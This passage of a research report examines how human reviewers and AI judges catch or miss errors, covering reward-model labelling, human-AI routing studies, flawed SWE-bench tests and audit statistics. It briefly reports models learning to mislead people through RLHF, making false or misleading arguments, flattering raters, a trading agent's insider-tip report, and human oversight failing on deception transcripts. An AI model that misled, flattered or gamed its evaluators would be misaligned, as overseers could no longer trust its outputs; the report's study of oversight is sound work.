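When answers can be checked, the judge's own verdict may be enough to direct reviewers. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Two reviewers found wrong translations in 117 of 275 items from FOLIO and 42 of 100 from MALLS. A language model then judged each translation correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed corrections. The "uncertain" category included sentences with more than one defensible reading.

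Brunello and colleagues could bring FOLIO to 90% accuracy by sending people the items that the model had flagged, with less than 20% of the dataset reviewed. Without that guidance, people would have had to review more than 76%. Routing explains only part of this difference. Reaching 90% means correcting at least 90 of the 275 items, but people would review fewer than 55, so the model's own corrections must account for the rest.

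The audit can also be used to check whether ambiguous sentences are mistranslated more often. In FOLIO, 76% of the ambiguous sentences had a wrong translation, compared with 35% of the others. In MALLS, whose translations GPT-4 wrote, the figures were 37% and 47%. A reviewer who checked the ambiguous sentences first would have found errors at a higher rate than average in FOLIO and at a slightly lower rate than average in MALLS. One possible reason for the lower rate is that an ambiguous sentence has several acceptable translations, so a translator has more ways to be right. Brunello and colleagues had human labels for ambiguity, so the difference between the datasets does not come from poor predictions of which sentences were ambiguous.

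### Choosing labels that retrain a reward model

The gain formula treats each review as affecting one output. A label that goes into a reward model's training data can also change the scores of similar answers, so the formula may greatly underestimate its value. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) selects answers for labelling where the reward model and the language model it is meant to train conflict.

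For each prompt, the language model writes several answers, eight in the main experiments. The developer records each answer's reward $r$ and the probability $p$ with which the language model would write it, then calculates

$$\text{conflict} = \left|\frac{r-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\ln p-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}\right|.$$

The method standardizes the rewards and log-probabilities using their means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ across answers to the same prompt, which puts them on a common scale. An answer whose reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 1 standard deviation below average has a conflict of 2.5. The method selects prompts where the reward model and the language model rank the answers differently and the average conflict is high. It then retrains the reward model on the new labels and uses it to train the language model again.

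A conflict can mean either that the reward model has learned something useful that the language model lacks, or that the reward model is wrong. In one example, the reward model gave a high reward to instructions for secretly dumping toxic chemicals, because its training data had not covered environmental harm. The method can't distinguish these two kinds of conflict, so it sends both kinds for labelling.

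Liu and colleagues compared conflict-based selection with choosing the same number of answers at random. On a helpfulness dataset, a separate reward model scored the final language model at 3.36 with conflict-based selection, 1.03 with random selection, and −2.32 with no new labels. Conflict-based selection also did better on a safety dataset.

Selecting fewer answers with more extreme conflicts gave the best results. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method finds the most valuable answers, but randomly chosen sets also gave better results as they shrank, so part of the trend must have another cause. The comparison between sets of equal size is stronger evidence.

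The feedback in these experiments came from other reward models or GPT-4o, not from people, so the results do not show what would happen if the selected answers divided human raters. Answers on which two models conflict might include many that divide people, such as a blunt refusal that some want and others dislike. If three people labeled such an answer, their labels could favor either side by chance, and retraining would then apply that chance result to every similar answer. Before retraining, a developer could have several people label a sample of the selected answers and treat the ones they disagree on as a question of policy.

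## What human review corrects and what human agreement hides

Three studies measured how often people are right where an AI model is wrong, first in fact-checking, then on a broader mix of tasks, and finally on tasks related to AI safety. Rishub Jain led or co-led all three, so they share methods and are not fully independent. They also routed items to people mainly by confidence scores, so they test routing by human disagreement only indirectly.

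### Three attempts to combine people and AI

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues had the clearest success. Giving people the sentences on which the AI rater was least sure worked better than using either people or the AI rater alone. The researchers chose the best confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the result, which slightly inflates it, but a range of cut-offs beat the AI rater alone. The method worked because the AI rater's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, and because people's accuracy fell more slowly than the AI rater's as that confidence fell.

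Neither condition held reliably on a broader set of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with 420 people on science questions, long documents, searchable facts and transcripts of possibly deceptive AI assistants. On 952 test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of about four correct answers over the model alone, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance.

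People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so a router that picked the right answer whenever either had it would have reached about 78% accuracy. The rules kept the model's answer on at least 93% of items, but sending people more of the doubtful ones would not have helped much. On the 122 test items where the model was least confident, the human majority was right 35.2% of the time and the model 37.7%. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, people were 11 percentage points more accurate than the model on the doubtful sentences. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence was no better than guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

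Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which people and models were closer in accuracy, and collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. Perfect routing between Sonnet and committees of three people working without AI help would have added 12.7 points to Sonnet's accuracy. On the held-out items, perfect routing would have reached 79.1% accuracy with the committees, compared with 74.9% with Google's Gemini in their place, because Sonnet's mistakes overlapped more with Gemini's than with the committees'.

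The table uses the held-out items for the safety tasks, where Sonnet did slightly better than it did overall.

| Study | AI alone | Human majority | Best routing tested | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | – |
| Xu and colleagues, mixed tasks | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues, safety tasks | 67.0% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

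The last row makes routing look better than the average loss of 0.3 points reported earlier, because it pools all the items and shows the best rule. Even that rule captured only about a twelfth of the possible gain.

The missed corrections were concentrated in the tasks closest to safety oversight. One rule used the consistency of the model's answers to decide when to send a question to a person, and another had a language model read each question and decide who should answer it. On the three datasets about unsafe plans and deception, both rules missed the same errors, about 59% of those that people could have corrected. On the other five datasets, both missed the same 3% to 4%. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks certain, so a rule based on consistency never sends the question to a person. On unsafe tasks for a household robot, this rule missed 39 human corrections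 because Sonnet's answers were unanimous.

Two small groups of items come closer to testing human disagreement itself. One rule sent people 83 extra items on which the three raters had all answered differently. Using the committee's answer on these items fixed 17 of Sonnet's errors but added 16. On another 77 items, all three raters agreed on an answer that most of Sonnet's runs rejected, and siding with the raters would have fixed 21 errors and added 14. Both groups are too small to settle much, but the first result is what we should expect when a committee has no real majority.

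### Why AI help can raise scores but reduce corrections

An AI assistant might help reviewers who struggle with difficult outputs. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

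The second kind raised the committees' overall accuracy by two points. The published figures allow a split by whether Gemini, working alone, was right.

| Items | Committees without help | Committees with Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini right (63% of items) | 78% | 89% |
| Gemini wrong (37% of items) | 36% | 22% |
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Committees became more accurate mainly by agreeing more often with Gemini, which was right on most items, but they corrected far fewer of its errors. A rater who always copied Gemini would score about 63.4%, higher than the committees did without help, but would correct none of its errors.

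Help of this kind improves blanket review but makes selective review, where reviewers are there to catch the evaluator's mistakes, less effective. By the gain formula, replacing all of Gemini's answers with those of unassisted committees would lower accuracy by about one point, while using assisted committees would raise it by about one point. But a perfect router could reach 76.6% accuracy with the unassisted committees and only about 71% with the assisted ones.

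With the first kind of help, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%, and accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after getting insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The answer key labels the report as not deceptive, and three unassisted raters agreed. Three others, who saw Sonnet's reasons for each answer, all deferred to Sonnet and called the report deceptive, although they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

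Listing alternatives did not keep raters from choosing wrong answers either. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but the right one was on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a deception dataset and 16% on a dataset of reply preferences. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so the reasons given probably persuaded them.

The assisted and unassisted raters took part in separate studies, and nothing shows that Shi and colleagues assigned them at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the effect. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues is a better guide to what causes the effect. They gave nine separate groups different parts of the AI rater's output and compared these groups with one that worked unassisted. All the groups worked on sentences where the AI rater had low confidence.

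- Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict together were right about 86% of the time when the AI was right, against 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help.
- Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.
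- Raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts did about as well as raters without help in both cases. They may have ignored the arguments.

Evidence can help a rater even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, because the rater can read the same quotation and conclude something else. A finished argument gives the rater less material for forming a separate judgment. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people who over-rely on AI are often reasonably giving up some accuracy to save effort, since checking an argument properly can take as long as doing the task.

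Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. Showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from people adopting the model's correct suggestions.

They also tried splitting tasks into smaller questions, which failed in a different way on the deception transcripts. The model split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and people answered the resulting questions. None of those questions covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which was the purpose of the review, and all 17 final answers on these transcripts were wrong.

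Help that works at first may also stop working. In the fact-checking study, routing the doubtful sentences to people who saw evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for people without help. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because many of the assisted raters may have done the task before. In a later round, routing the sentences to practised raters without help gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

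A developer can keep reviewers more independent by having them record a verdict before they see the judge's. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this but did not test it themselves. Recording verdicts first would also stop reviewers' deference from inflating the judge's measured accuracy.

### How often people agree on a wrong answer

The completeness claim is that few serious errors lie among outputs on which people agree. Two kinds of error could make it false. In the first, the judge is wrong and people would all notice if asked, as with the unanimous sentence pairs where Claude 3 Sonnet missed the shared human label. Ordinary reviewers can correct these errors once the developer sends them the output. In the second, people make the same mistake as the judge, so more votes from the same pool only make the wrong answer look safer.

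The fact-checking data suggest that some sentences misled many raters at once. If each rater had the average 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority was right only 80.6% of the time.

On the safety tasks, agreement within a committee was a weak sign that its answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.64. The committees were right about 60% of the time on the items used for this test. If between half and nine tenths of their right answers were unanimous, then by a rough calculation from the AUROC, 22% to 31% of their unanimous answers were wrong. This error rate should be lower on everyday outputs, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which people and models both make mistakes.

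Unanimous raters were wrong much more often when their answer conflicted with the model's. On the 77 items where three raters agreed with each other but not with Sonnet, the raters were right on 21 and Sonnet on 14. If each item has only one right answer, both were wrong on the other 42, so the raters were wrong on 56 of the 77. These items are a small and unusual selection, but they show that agreement among three raters can be poor evidence that an answer is right, even when the raters have not seen the model's answer.

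AI evaluators have the same weakness. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight AI-generated answers all agreed. On three tests, between 13.4% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a fourth test, written to be difficult for experts, 79.0% were wrong. These figures don't estimate how often people who agree are wrong, but they show that agreement is a much weaker sign of correctness on harder questions.

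### Why people make the same mistakes

Raters often judge what they cannot easily check by how it looks. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in answers written in an assertive style. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators judged dense answers with many references to be good, whether or not the references were credible. The evaluators also gave different reasons for scores they all agreed on. A developer who collects reasons along with ratings can therefore find some disagreements that the ratings don't show.

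Flattery can move many ratings in the same direction. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering AI's answers about 9% higher in quality than those of a less flattering one, and trusted it more. A difference of this size won't make everyone agree, but it won't divide people either, so reviewers couldn't detect the effect of flattery from the spread of votes.

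Training on human approval can make errors harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people check a model's answers under time limits, before and after it was trained on human feedback. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often after the training, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

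Persuasion can rely on outright falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which people or language models argued for wrong answers. The language models made false statements in 51% of their conversations and misleading but technically true ones in 37%. The misleading statements nearly always came with false ones, so checking individual facts would expose many of these arguments. Flagging misleading statements would be harder for reviewers, because judges agreed less about that category than about any other.

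Some tasks are too hard for the raters. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the human majority in the study by Xu and colleagues was right on 12.5% of items. On one dataset in the safety study, committees judging whether an AI's message was deceptive were right 46.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Adding raters does not help with questions like these, because when most people lean towards the wrong answer, a larger panel is more likely to pick it.

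People who don't know the answer may also give the same fallback answer. On some logic puzzles, two of the three raters answered "unknown" to every part, and a routing rule selected their shared answer over the model's less consistent but correct one. Misread instructions can have a similar effect. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 cases in which the majority of human annotators disagreed with the majority of three models about a user's intent, and found two systematic kinds of annotator mistake.

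Finally, the rater pool may include too few of the people who would object. Suppose 20% of a product's users would find an answer unacceptable, but only 2% of the rater pool would. Ten raters would all accept the answer 82% of the time, while ten randomly chosen users would all accept it only 11% of the time. The problem is realistic, since all three complementarity studies recruited their raters through the same platform, Prolific. In *Whose Gold?*, two crowdworkers sometimes agreed on one winner while two experts agreed on the other.

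### How unanimous reviewers passed flawed coding tests

The best measured case of people agreeing and being wrong comes from SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. It gives a model a reported problem in real software to fix, then runs tests on the fix. The tests are ordinary programs rather than language models, but like an automated evaluator, they determine whether an AI output is good.

Some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer reported a serious problem, which is a strict version of using disagreement as a warning. The rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for the new benchmark, so all three reviewers had found each of those tasks free of serious faults.

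Many faults survived the benchmark's original human review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Another task described only one bug, but its tests covered three.

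OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of these unanimous approvals were wrong. The reviewers were professionals who had passed an entry test, but they were not necessarily experts in the software concerned, and they may have found it hard to imagine a valid solution that differed from the one in front of them.

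Human agreement had hidden these faults until a capable model's repeated failures revealed them. Such failures may not remain a reliable signal, because a model that has seen the answers can pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on its memory of the software's release notes.

### Auditing outputs that nobody disputes

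A developer can estimate how common hidden errors are by auditing a random sample of uncontested outputs. Auditors check each output more thoroughly than the original raters did and count the failures. The sample has to be random because auditors find more errors per check in a hand-picked sample, like the 138 coding tasks, but can't tell from it how common errors are among all uncontested outputs.

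Suppose the auditors check 300 outputs and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

If auditors check a sample of 300 uncontested outputs and find no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in a sample that size at least 95% of the time. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked. The limit is higher if the auditors find any failures.

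| Outputs checked | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A small audit is enough to find a widespread problem. If 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, a random sample of 20 would have had a 97% chance of including at least one flawed task. OpenAI could have found the problem in 2024 by giving 20 randomly chosen tasks to the kind of team it used in 2026.

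If failures are as rare as one output in a thousand, 300 checks will find none about 74% of the time. An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate still allows 10,000 failures in a million outputs. Lowering that limit to one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 checks with no failures. Where a single failure could do serious harm, it therefore makes more sense to check every output of that kind or to restrict what the model may do.

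The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, 300 clean checks support a limit of 2%, not 1%. On the safety tasks, unassisted committees got the right answer on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. If auditors recognised failures at that rate, the limit would be about 2.7%. At the rate for committees that had seen Sonnet's suggestions, it would be nearly 5%. If the auditors share the raters' misconception completely, a clean audit provides no evidence about that error.

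Auditors therefore need something the raters lacked, such as expert knowledge, more time, access to sources or the ability to run the code. They should not see the judge's verdict first. To estimate how many failures they miss, a developer can mix in outputs with known errors. If auditors catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they recognise about 80% of failures, and the limit from 300 clean checks rises to about 1.25%. The test is fair only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones.

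New evidence can also help reviewers choose some of the answers to check. In *Unanimously Wrong*, researchers gave the AI models retrieved evidence against their unanimous answer and asked again. The models changed 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of their right ones. Checking the answers that changed would find errors at a higher rate than random checks, but would still miss 73.5% to 86.0% of the errors. Telling the models to play devil's advocate without new evidence changed none of 746 answers.

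An early audit can help decide where later checks should go. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) applies this idea to records that a language model had labelled for a statistical study. In a first audit of 350 records, the model's misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias, so the next checks went to records the model had not flagged. After the researchers added a rule about location, misses accounted for about half of the bias, and the next checks were split between flagged and unflagged records. A developer could similarly start with random samples of contested and uncontested outputs, then move reviewers to where they correct the most serious errors.

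Each failure found in an audit can also help developers find similar ones. Most of the flawed coding tests either required details that the task never specified or tested for extra features. After finding one test that required an unmentioned function name, a developer could search all 500 tasks for others like it, including those on which every reviewer had agreed.
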